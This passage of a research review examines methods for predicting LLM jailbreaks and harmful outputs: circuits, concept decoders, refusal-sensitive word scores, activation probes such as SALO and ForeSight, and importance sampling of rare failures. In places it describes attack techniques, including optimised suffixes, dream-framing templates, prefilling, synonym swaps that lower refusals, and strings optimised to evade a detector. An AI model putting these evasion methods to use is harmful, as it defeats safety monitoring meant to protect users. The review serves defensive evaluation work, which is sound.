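Four of the 30 attacks (13.3 per cent) succeeded. The first three measures did not correlate significantly with success, but rerouting did (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). The 95 per cent confidence interval for r runs from 0.189 to 0.722, so the true correlation could be weak or quite strong. With only four successes, relabelling one or two prompts could change the result considerably.

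The correlation also came almost entirely from one kind of attack, in which the prompt moves from a harmless topic to a related harmful one. All 16 attacks that used better-known methods, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, failed. Among 11 topic-changing attacks, the four successes had rerouting values of at least 0.88 and the seven failures had values of at most 0.67. A threshold of 0.8 separates these successes from the failures perfectly, but Wagle and colleagues chose it after seeing the outcomes.

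They then tried the same procedure on 500 more pairs, and the attack succeeded in 42 of them. Rerouting was exactly zero for every pair, because the harmless prompt and the attack were about unrelated subjects, such as polar bears and hacking, and their graphs had no paths in common to compare. The measure can't distinguish successes from failures in such cases, and even for topic-changing attacks it requires a suitable harmless counterpart.

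Wagle and colleagues also disabled the three strongest new features in each of the four successful attacks, but this did not restore refusal in any of them. The abstract nevertheless claims that such interventions improve robustness and that the experiments covered several models, while the paper reports only one model and no successful intervention. Even if the correlation holds, calculating the rerouting for an attack requires running the model on it, and reading the model's answer would then be a simpler way to tell whether the attack worked.

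Another approach is to find the parts of a model that produce a jailbroken answer. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues looked for a "circuit", a small set of connections between a model's components that can reproduce a behaviour. They note that earlier research on circuits mostly used small models and artificial tasks, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In Llama-2-7B, they used 100 jailbreaks, each a harmful request with an optimised string added to the end, to find a circuit of about 80,000 connections, 5 per cent of the total.

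In a test on 50 other jailbreaks, the model chose the first token of its reply with the circuit removed, and the complete model then wrote the rest. The best version restored refusal in 48 per cent of cases for requests about hacking and stealing, and in 80 per cent for a broader set of harmful requests. A random first token restored it in 28 and 30 per cent respectively, so a fair amount of the improvement comes from disturbing the start of the reply.

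Despite its title, the study doesn't measure detection, because Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test the method on harmless requests, which a detector must distinguish from jailbreaks. Without the circuit, the model often repeated tokens and nearly always produced the same output, so it might have refused harmless requests too. All the jailbreaks came from one attack method, so the results don't show whether other kinds of jailbreak use the same circuit.

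In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) make prediction itself the goal. They trained an encoder network to compress a model's activations into 16 active "concepts" per token, chosen from a dictionary of 32,768. A second network, the decoder, receives only these concepts and answers questions about the model's behaviour. They first trained the two networks together to predict how passages of web text continue, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model had assumed about its users.

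Huang and colleagues argue that a system that can do this kind of task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. Prediction is a more demanding test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, because the model's behaviour can show that a prediction is wrong. But people may not understand the model as well as the decoder does, since the decoder is itself a large language model.

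Huang and colleagues combined three jailbreak templates with 50 harmful actions and sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B until each combination produced a harmful one, discarding the few that failed ten times. They gave the decoder concepts from the prompt but not from the answer, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. Another model judged whether the decoder's reply mentioned the harmful action. For a template that presents the request as part of a dream, it did in 50 per cent of cases, compared with less than 30 per cent for every other method they tested. Results for the other two templates were uneven, and in one case removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the rate.

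This test contains only successful jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the decoder distinguishes them from failures. A decoder that mentioned the harmful action for every prompt would score 100 per cent, even if the model refused half of them. Some of the prompts may also have a low elicitation probability, since one harmful answer in ten tries was enough for inclusion. To test prediction properly, researchers would need to take prompts with a range of elicitation probabilities and compare the decoder's answers with those probabilities.

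### Predicting refusal from words

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides the best evidence that an internal account of refusal can predict something about new text. Adding a single unrelated harmful word to the end of prompts that models had often answered raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models.

To measure the effect, they added 24 harmful words, one at a time, to each of 96 prompts, and did the same with neutral words of similar length. The average difference between the activations for harmful and neutral words, taken just before the reply, gave a direction related to refusal. They then scored 71,583 words for Qwen3.5-4B by adding each one to 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse and measuring how far it moved the activations along this direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the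 highest scores. Words for styles of writing, such as "whimsical", had some of the lowest.

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores by choosing 40 words from across the range and adding them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1 per cent of the table lowered the refusal rate by 16.5 points, while words from the top 1 per cent raised it by 36.7 points. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92, where 1 would mean the scores ranked all the words correctly. For the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

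The scores were also better than human intuition at finding words that reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues had chosen 24 words they expected to have this effect, including educational, professional and fictional terms, but none of the categories did. The scan found stylistic words that reduced refusals. A simple statistical model could predict much of a word's score from the numbers that represent it before the first layer (rank correlation 0.78), without running the rest of the network.

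These count as predictions because the researchers tested them on prompts and words that they had not used to find the direction. They also developed the method on one model before applying it to seven others. They did not describe the word tests as registered in advance. The one prediction they say they fixed in a written plan was that shifting Qwen3.5-4B's activations by a set amount would reduce refusals of harmless prompts by at least 2 percentage points without making the model's behaviour worse on three other tests. Refusals fell by 2.9 points, and the model passed two of the three other tests. On the third, which concerned harmful answers, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an increase above the 2-point limit.

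The scores predict refusals much better than they predict harmful outputs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most sensitive word in harmful prompts with a milder synonym, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the share of harmful answers rose by 4 points at most. Some of the replacements probably changed the request. When two language models compared the edited harmful prompts with the originals, one classified 58 per cent as still making the same request, and the other 71 per cent.

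A word's effect also depends on the text around it. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile in harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but at the 70th in harmless prompts that it nearly always answered. Across all the words, the two rankings correlated at only 0.32. In the experiment that produced the direction, about 30 per cent of the change in activations was common to all prompts and words, 15 per cent depended on the word alone, and 55 per cent depended on the prompt or on the particular combination of prompt and word. Much of that 55 per cent may have no effect on refusal, but it gives some idea of how much a list of separate words leaves out.

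Choosing between synonyms was harder than finding the sensitive word. In harmless prompts, replacing that word with a random synonym reduced refusals by 4 to 24 points, and using the synonym with the lowest score reduced them by only another 2 to 8. The difference between the two words' scores barely predicted which replacements would have the largest effect, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.16. The change in activations that a replacement caused predicted this much better, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.80, but measuring it requires running the model on the new prompt.

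## Predicting the answer from the model's activations

A probe can use the activations a model computes while processing a prompt to estimate what kind of reply the model will give. It needs only one pass over the prompt and no finished answer, so an operator could run a probe on every prompt users send.

### Building and testing a probe

Researchers start with a set of prompts, each with a label such as "harmful output" or "harmless output". They run the model on every prompt and save the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. Then they fit a classifier to most of the examples and test it on the rest.

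The simplest classifier is a logistic regression:

estimate = sigmoid(w · a(x) + w₀), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a(x) is the activation for the prompt x, w contains one weight for each number in the activation, and w₀ is a constant. The sigmoid turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and w₀ until the estimates match the training labels as closely as possible.

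In the earlier two-number example, suppose fitting gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and w₀ = −5. The harmful prompt, with activation (4, 7), scores 8 − 5 = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.95. The harmless prompt, with activation (1, 3), scores 3 − 5 = −2, which gives an estimate of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both correctly. The weights in this example lie along the refusal direction, but fitting can give any direction that separates the labels.

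A probe's test results depend heavily on the test prompts. If they come from the same collection as the training prompts, the test is "in distribution". A test on another collection, or on a held-out attack, is "out of distribution" and better indicates how the probe would handle prompts that nobody anticipated.

### Malicious prompts and harmful outputs

Papers on probes often mix predicting whether a prompt is malicious with predicting whether the output will be harmful. A person can judge whether a prompt is malicious by reading it, but whether the output will be harmful also depends on the model and its settings.

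Harmful requests can produce very few harmful answers. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) sent 550 harmful requests from the HarmEval test set to two models and had three other language models judge each answer. All three judges labelled 159 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful, but only 9 of Qwen3-8B's. For Qwen, 458 answers received no "harmful" votes. A perfect detector of malicious prompts would flag all 550 requests for both models, but nearly all of its flags for Qwen would be wrong as predictions of harmful output.

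If harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations, as Zhao and colleagues found, a probe that measures only harmfulness does little to predict whether the model will refuse.

### Known attacks and held-out attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025, first released in 2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained probes to predict harmful outputs. They used 10,800 prompts, made up of 300 harmful requests and the versions produced by applying 35 attack methods to each request. They ran five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on these prompts and labeled the answers with the HarmBench judge.

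Most attempts failed. The median method succeeded 4 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 26 per cent on Ministral 8B, the most vulnerable model. Kirch and colleagues therefore trained and tested each probe on equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. Without this step, a probe that always predicted failure would look accurate.

Balancing the data also makes the probe's estimates too high for the original mixture. Suppose 4 per cent of attempts really succeed, and a probe trained on balanced data gives one attempt an estimate of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. Correcting for the mixture means multiplying these odds by 4/96:

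4 × 4/96 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of 1/7, or about 14 per cent. So even an accurate probe's output is not an elicitation probability unless someone adjusts it for how common failures are.

On known attack methods, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70 per cent accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But every method appeared in both the training and the test data, and some methods work much better than others, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising the method. Against Qwen, the median method succeeded 10 per cent of the time and the best more than 60 per cent.

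To remove this advantage, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Mean accuracy was typically below 70 per cent. Many probes did worse than guessing, and only a small share exceeded 80 per cent. Accuracy was consistently higher for Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as a model without explicit safety training.

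The published abstract states that "transfer is attack-family-specific" and concludes that different jailbreaks work through distinct internal mechanisms. The first claim follows from the results more directly than the second. A probe that fails on a new method has learned features that the method doesn't share, but the methods could still share a feature that the probe didn't have to learn in training. Kirch and colleagues accept this and say they mean only features simple enough for current probes to find.

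They also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They changed its activations to move the probe's prediction towards success or failure, then had the judge label the answers to 100 plain harmful requests. Changes towards success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and changes towards failure reduced it. Probes built from a small neural network worked better for this than linear ones, although their accuracy was only slightly higher. The features used by the probes therefore influence the answer, even though they didn't carry over reliably from one attack method to another.

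### Learning the form of a prompt

Probes for malicious prompts can have the same problem in a more extreme form. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes trained and tested on the same pair of prompt collections, one malicious and one harmless, were more than 98 per cent accurate.

They then trained probes on harmless instructions from Alpaca and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was between 0 and 30.5 per cent on HarmBench's harmful requests, which the probes had not seen, and between 0.4 and 43.4 per cent on those in AdvBench. The probes did much better on unseen harmless prompts, classifying 79 to 95 per cent correctly. Larger models did not help. The two HarmBench results were 29.0 and 7.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but 13.0 and 0.5 per cent for the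 70B version.

Near-zero accuracy on HarmBench means that the probes consistently classified its malicious requests as harmless, whereas random guessing would have correctly identified about half. One possible reason is that many HarmBench requests are instructions, like the harmless prompts in Alpaca, while the malicious training prompts were mostly questions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well in distribution but would classify malicious instructions as harmless.

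Wang and colleagues tested in several ways whether probes learn such superficial patterns. They first trained a classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, without the model's activations. It was 84 to 100 per cent accurate in distribution, and above 95 per cent for most combinations of collections. High in-distribution accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found a representation of harm, because counting words can give nearly the same result.

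They also used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these rewrites correctly as harmless, and classified the rest as malicious. (A caption in the paper describes this accuracy as high, which contradicts the paper's text and numbers.) When GPT-4o then changed the form of the harmless prompts but kept their content, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent.

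Individual words also caused false positives. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless prompts from the XSTest test set, which use alarming words in innocent contexts, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process. Taking activations from earlier layers or using other classifiers did not solve the problem.

The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts were harmful. Three models classified at least 96.5 per cent of the prompts correctly in each of four collections, including HarmBench. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned a shortcut, which worked because the training data paired malicious prompts with harmless ones in a different form. Training on harmless prompts in the same form as the malicious ones would at least make that shortcut useless.

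### After the first token

ForeSight, the method from the HarmEval example, predicts harmful outputs rather than malicious prompts. It uses activations from just after the model produces the first token of its answer, so strictly speaking it detects harmful outputs instead of predicting them.

The method fits a simple classifier at each layer to find the activation values most useful for separating harmful from harmless answers. It groups values that rise and fall together, replaces each group with its average, and gives more weight to layers that performed well on a separate validation set. In one case, these steps reduced 92,160 activation values to 648. A small neural network then estimates the probability of a harmful answer.

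Wang and colleagues report their results mainly as F1 scores, which combine two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the detector flags. ForeSight's published scores appear to be the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless answers. A detector that calls everything harmless can't score above 50 on that scale.

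ForeSight scored 64 to 79 for Llama-3.1-8B and 72 to 83 for Qwen3-8B across five collections of prompts, when trained and tested on prompts from the same collection. On Llama it misclassified 12 to 35 per cent of answers. It had the highest F1 in nine of the ten comparisons with other detectors.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few harmful answers. ForeSight's best F1 score, 83.06, came from Qwen's answers to HarmEval, with an accuracy of 98.94 per cent. A text classifier had the same accuracy but an F1 of 49.73. Both sets of figures fit a test on 94 answers, only one of them harmful, in which the text classifier labelled every answer harmless and ForeSight flagged the harmful answer and one harmless one. A rival probe, Latent Guard, has an accuracy of 97.87 per cent and an F1 of 50.00, which would fit flagging the harmful answer and two harmless ones, with F1 calculated for harmful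 answers only. If so, the gap between ForeSight's 83.06 and Latent Guard's 50.00 comes from one extra false alarm and a different way of calculating F1.

Wang and colleagues also trained on one collection at a time and tested on the other four. Average F1 fell to 42–59 for Llama and 59–72 for Qwen. This was still better than the rival probes in the same test, but the Llama score was below 50 with two of the five training collections. Unlike Kirch and colleagues' test, this one doesn't isolate new attack methods, because different collections may contain similar jailbreaks.

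The main tests included only answers on which all three judges agreed. For Llama on HarmEval, this excluded 122 of 550 answers. ForeSight's scores for excluded answers tended to rise with the number of judges who considered them harmful, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34. Error rates would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, which includes ambiguous answers.

The first token may carry some information that the prompt lacks. Wang and colleagues' trained classifier was less accurate when they applied it to activations from just before that token. But they did not retrain it for that position, so a probe designed for prompts alone might have done better.

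In a small further experiment, they used the forecast to choose a different first token for 25 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from Llama. They found a low-risk first token for 21 of them, and 17 of the resulting answers were safe. Ordinary resampling might also have produced safe answers to some of these prompts, but they did not test this.

### Reading the request before the attack takes effect

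Another approach takes activations from the middle of the prompt, where some attacks can't affect them. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the positions that contribute most to refusal. They ran a model on pairs of prompts, such as requests about making a bomb and making a cake, then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one to see where this caused a refusal. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the intermediate layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It was weaker towards the end of the prompt, where most probes take their activations.

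A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If an attacker adds an optimised string after a harmful request, the string can change the activations at the end of the prompt but not those of the request. A detector that examines the earlier positions can therefore still find the original signal. This argument doesn't apply to jailbreaks that put a story or instructions before the request, because the earlier text can change the request's activations.

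Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO on this principle. It scans activations across a range of layers and all token positions for local patterns and keeps the strongest response to each. They trained it to recognise malicious prompts, using about 5,500 examples from which they had removed known jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. They then measured how many prompts it caught from three kinds of attack excluded from its training data: forcing the model's answer to begin with agreement ("prefilling"), adding an optimised string, and disguising the request in readable text.

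| Held-out attack | Qwen2.5 7B: linear probe / SALO | Mistral 7B: linear probe / SALO | Llama 3.1 8B: linear probe / SALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 96.5 / 99.4% | 68.1 / 99.4% | 87.3 / 98.8% |
| Optimised string | 82.9 / 88.3% | 71.0 / 96.5% | 64.2 / 85.4% |
| Readable disguise | 99.2 / 98.8% | 32.0 / 98.8% | 98.8 / 100.0% |

These results on held-out attacks are much better than those of Kirch and colleagues, but SALO has the easier task of recognising that a request is malicious, regardless of how the model responds. The test requests also came from a standard collection of plainly harmful ones, so the tests varied the attack more than the harm requested.

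The detection rates also don't show how many successful jailbreaks SALO caught. On Llama, 11.7 per cent of the attempts with an optimised string succeeded when there was no detector, and SALO missed 14.6 per cent of all attempts with such a string. Every successful attempt could therefore be among those it missed. This is unlikely, but ruling it out would require separate detection rates for successful and failed attempts.

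When Hu and colleagues averaged their detector's responses over all positions instead of using the strongest one, detection of disguised requests on Llama fell from 100 per cent to zero. They interpret this as evidence that the signal is concentrated at a few positions, so averaging dilutes it.

Hu and colleagues also tried optimising strings specifically to evade SALO. It still caught 84.3 per cent of the prompts, and only 7 per cent produced harmful answers, partly because the added strings sometimes destroyed the meaning of the request. However, the optimisation prioritised evading the detector over getting a harmful answer, and an attacker who balanced the two differently might do better. They also warn that SALO may miss encoded requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful, and that they have not established how well the choice of layers carries over to models with 70 billion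 parameters or more.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can often recognise harmful requests when asked, so David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, followed the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify the input. They took the activations at the end of this instruction for the probe, then removed the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer.

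They used 13 collections of jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary conversations, and held out one collection at a time. Across the nine collections that contained malicious prompts, the instruction raised the average AUC by 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.032 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe already had an AUC close to the maximum. The instruction helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and collection.

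The class names made little difference to the ranking. Asking the model to label the prompt "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well on Llama and Gemma as asking whether the prompt was malicious or benign. Adding an irrelevant sentence had almost no effect on Llama. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification makes the activations easier to separate, but they don't claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself.

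An average gain can hide large changes in both directions. On Llama, the classification instruction raised the AUC for HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully lowered the AUC for another collection from 0.83 to 0.63.

Even the lower HarmBench figure seems hard to reconcile with *False Sense of Security*, in which probes on the same Llama model recognised at most 29 per cent of HarmBench requests. The results differ for at least two reasons. First, David and Fomin trained on many more collections, which makes a shortcut that works for only one pair of them less useful. Second, AUC measures only whether malicious prompts rank above harmless ones. A probe that gives every malicious prompt an estimate of 0.4 and every harmless prompt 0.1 has a perfect AUC of 1, but it misses every malicious prompt if the threshold is 0.5.

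Training on more collections of prompts doesn't close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. According to David and Fomin, earlier work by Fomin found that classifiers for malicious prompts had an AUC 0.08 to 0.16 lower on collections left out of training than in ordinary testing. David and Fomin describe their own detection rate, at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, as similar to that of McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes caught 43 per cent of malicious prompts in 2025.

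Probes are nevertheless already in use. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini models by combining activations from many positions, and David and Fomin say that probes of this type are deployed at production scale. David and Fomin tested several versions on their three models, again holding out one collection at a time. Adding an instruction improved the AUC in 110 of 120 combinations, with average gains of 0.004 to 0.045. The best instruction depended on the type of probe, so an operator would have to choose it by testing.

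### False alarms at scale

A false-positive rate that looks small in a test can produce far more false alarms than correct ones when malicious prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which one in a thousand is malicious. A probe catches 90 per cent of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, the rate that Hu and colleagues allowed on XSTest. The daily totals are then:

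correct flags = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 0.10 × 999,000 = 99,900

Only 900 of the 100,800 flagged prompts (about 0.9 per cent) are malicious, and another 100 malicious prompts are not flagged. If the service blocked every flagged prompt, someone who sent ten harmless prompts a day would have one blocked each day on average.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the probe also catches fewer malicious prompts. At the 1 per cent false-positive rate and 43 per cent detection rate in McKenzie and colleagues' result, the probe would raise 430 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, so about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. It would miss 570 malicious prompts. To catch 900 malicious prompts and have half its flags be correct, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent (900 / 999,000).

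Ordinary traffic should be easier than XSTest, which consists largely of prompts chosen to look suspicious. Hu and colleagues expect SALO's false-positive rate to be negligible in normal use, but they did not measure it on real traffic. An operator could also use the probe only to decide which prompts need a slower, more accurate check. In the first example, that check would examine 100,800 prompts a day instead of a million, but it could not catch the 100 malicious prompts the probe missed.

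## Estimating how often a single prompt fails

The accuracy of a probe's estimate depends on how closely the new prompt matches the probe's training data. Sending the same prompt to the model many times avoids this problem, because the share of harmful outputs directly measures the elicitation probability p(x). But when p(x) is small, this requires a very large number of samples.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

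Angell and colleagues measured how much testers can miss by collecting only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, without jailbreaks, to five open models. For each request, they collected one answer with greedy decoding and 10,000 at temperature 1, and used the StrongREJECT judge to label them all. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful output.

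| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it had answered more requests harmfully.

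If p(x) is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output is 0.01 per cent with one sample, about 10 per cent with 1,000 samples and 63 per cent with 10,000. A tester who sees no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples can be 95 per cent confident only that p(x) is below about 3 in 10,000, because a prompt with that failure rate would still produce 10,000 harmless outputs in a row about 5 per cent of the time. After a single harmless output, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.95.

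Some of the increase in the table may come from the judge's errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000, 63 per cent of perfectly safe requests would have at least one flagged output after 10,000 samples. Its error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo, since 82 per cent of requests had no flagged outputs, but it may be higher on other models. Human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rejected most of this judge's flags, although they were checking answers to jailbreaks.

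The share of requests with at least one harmful output also keeps rising as testers take more samples, so it has no natural stopping point. The elicitation probability of each request doesn't have this drawback. The simplest estimate of it is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of samples, n. Statisticians call this plain (or "naive") Monte Carlo sampling, and its typical error, as a fraction of p(x), is

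relative error = √((1 − p(x)) / (n × p(x)))

For p(x) = 1 in 10,000 and n = 10,000, the relative error is about 100 per cent, because the tester expects to see only one harmful output. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take about a million samples for this one prompt.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical method. They draw outputs from a second version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the difference between the two versions.

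Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the output y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the second model does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) × h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

The last expression multiplies and divides by Q(y), which changes nothing, but it is also an average over outputs from the second model. A tester can therefore draw n outputs from that model and calculate

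estimate = (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

The ratio P(y) / Q(y) is the output's weight. It is small for outputs that the second model produces more often than the original does, and large for those it produces less often. Each term in the sum has an expected value of p(x), so the estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions would approach p(x)). This requires only that the second model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

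Suppose the original model has just two possible harmful answers to a prompt. It gives answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so p(x) is 1 in 10,000. The second model gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1. Both answers then have a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate will be about

250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001

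The only uncertainty comes from how many of the 500 samples are harmful, which gives a relative error of about 4.5 per cent. Plain sampling with 500 samples has a relative error of about 450 per cent and would need about 5 million samples to match the second model's precision.

### When the weights are unequal

Now suppose the second model gives A with probability 0.499 and B with probability 0.001. It still fails half the time and the estimate is still unbiased, but A now has a weight of about 0.00016 and B has a weight of 0.02. About 61 per cent of 500-sample runs will contain no B and will give an estimate of about 0.00008, which is 20 per cent too low. There is no way to tell from the samples in these runs that an answer is missing. The relative error rises from 4.5 to 28 per cent.

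Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the second model's outputs that are harmful, and D measures how unequal the weights of those harmful outputs are. In both examples r is 0.5, but D rises from 0 in the first to about 19.6 in the second, which raises the squared error from 1/500 to about 40/500.

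Weights easily become unequal with language models, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model's probability is 2 per cent higher than the second model's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.02^200, or about 52. If it is 2 per cent lower at each token, the weight is about 0.018.

Angell and colleagues made their second model by steering the original's activations. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also makes the weights less equal. To limit this, they blended the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, so the ratios for the remaining tokens are all 1. They chose the steering strength and other settings using 10 per cent of the StrongREJECT requests, then used them for every request.

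### A saving of 10 to 20 times

With 1,000 samples per request from the second model, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Other comparisons used 500 samples. Angell and colleagues therefore report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, whereas the example with equal weights needed about 10,000 times fewer.

Part of the gap is real, because the weights are unequal and one group of settings can't suit every request. The rest comes from how they measured the saving. It is a ratio between two sample sizes that gave similar results, which is different from the ratio needed for equal precision. For a request with p(x) = 1 in 10,000, the reference value from 10,000 plain samples has a relative error of about 100 per cent, so even a perfect estimate would often disagree with it. The reference is better for more common failures, but still imprecise. Ten harmful outputs in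 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 0.00018.)

Angell and colleagues also left out requests that produced no harmful outputs in the 10,000 plain samples. Among requests with p(x) = 1 in 100,000, about 10 per cent would produce at least one harmful output by chance. These would stay in the comparison with a reference value at least ten times too high. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about accuracy for probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

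Some of the published estimates are far below that. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of zero usually means only that the second model gave no harmful answers in that run.

Estimates of zero also make estimators harder to compare, because some common error measures use the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate, which is undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that stays finite and lets the user penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Underestimates can matter more because they may hide a real failure, while an overestimate may only waste effort on a false alarm. In their experiments, as in those of Wu and Hilton in *Estimating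 the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the prompt varies at random and the model always picks the most probable token, so the estimated probability describes a population of prompts rather than a single one.

Importance sampling also worked for failures other than harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in reply to leading but harmless questions, with 20 questions for each behaviour. Its estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

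### Tests by other researchers

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. A model computes a probability for every token at every step, so researchers can use ordinary outputs to estimate how likely a rare token is, even if it never appears in them. Plain sampling would take about 100 billion outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10 per cent.

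They made their second model by adjusting the original's parameters instead of steering its activations. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the second model. This supports the expectation that the efficiency gain grows as failures become rarer. The estimates were still rough, however. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, typically about one in twenty estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. Harmfulness is also harder to work with, because it gives the training a less obvious target than the presence of a token does.

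In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared the method of Angell and colleagues with their own method, which samples only from the original model. Their method pauses at intervals, groups similar partial answers, and copies or discards some of them so that unusual groups get more continuations. Each partial answer has a weight, which the method adjusts to keep the estimate unbiased. For example, if it splits a partial answer with a weight of 0.01 into four copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0025.

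Liu and colleagues ran each method five times on three kinds of StrongREJECT request, using Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run. The last column below gives the standard error, calculated from the formula above, for the average of five plain-sampling runs of the same size.

| Kind of request | Reference probability | Error with steered model | Error with weighted ensemble | Plain sampling (calculated) |
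|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% | 28% |

Plain sampling would probably have done at least about as well as the better method, so these failures were too common to be a useful test. The comparison may also be unfair to Angell and colleagues. The steered model is meant to fail much more often than the original model, but it gave harmful answers in only 0.4 to 2.3 per cent of samples, and it failed less often than the original for two of the three kinds of request. Liu and colleagues had probably not tuned it well.

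Their other experiment shows how much unequal weights can increase the error. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write a toxic one, which it did about 12 times in a million. The second model produced toxic stories 45 per cent of the time, so with equal weights even 1,000 samples would have given an error of about 3.5 per cent. Instead, the estimates from 40 runs had a spread of about three times the true value, no better than plain sampling with the same total budget, and 11 per cent of them were zero. The weighted ensemble was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, even with the best of the settings that Liu and colleagues highlight.

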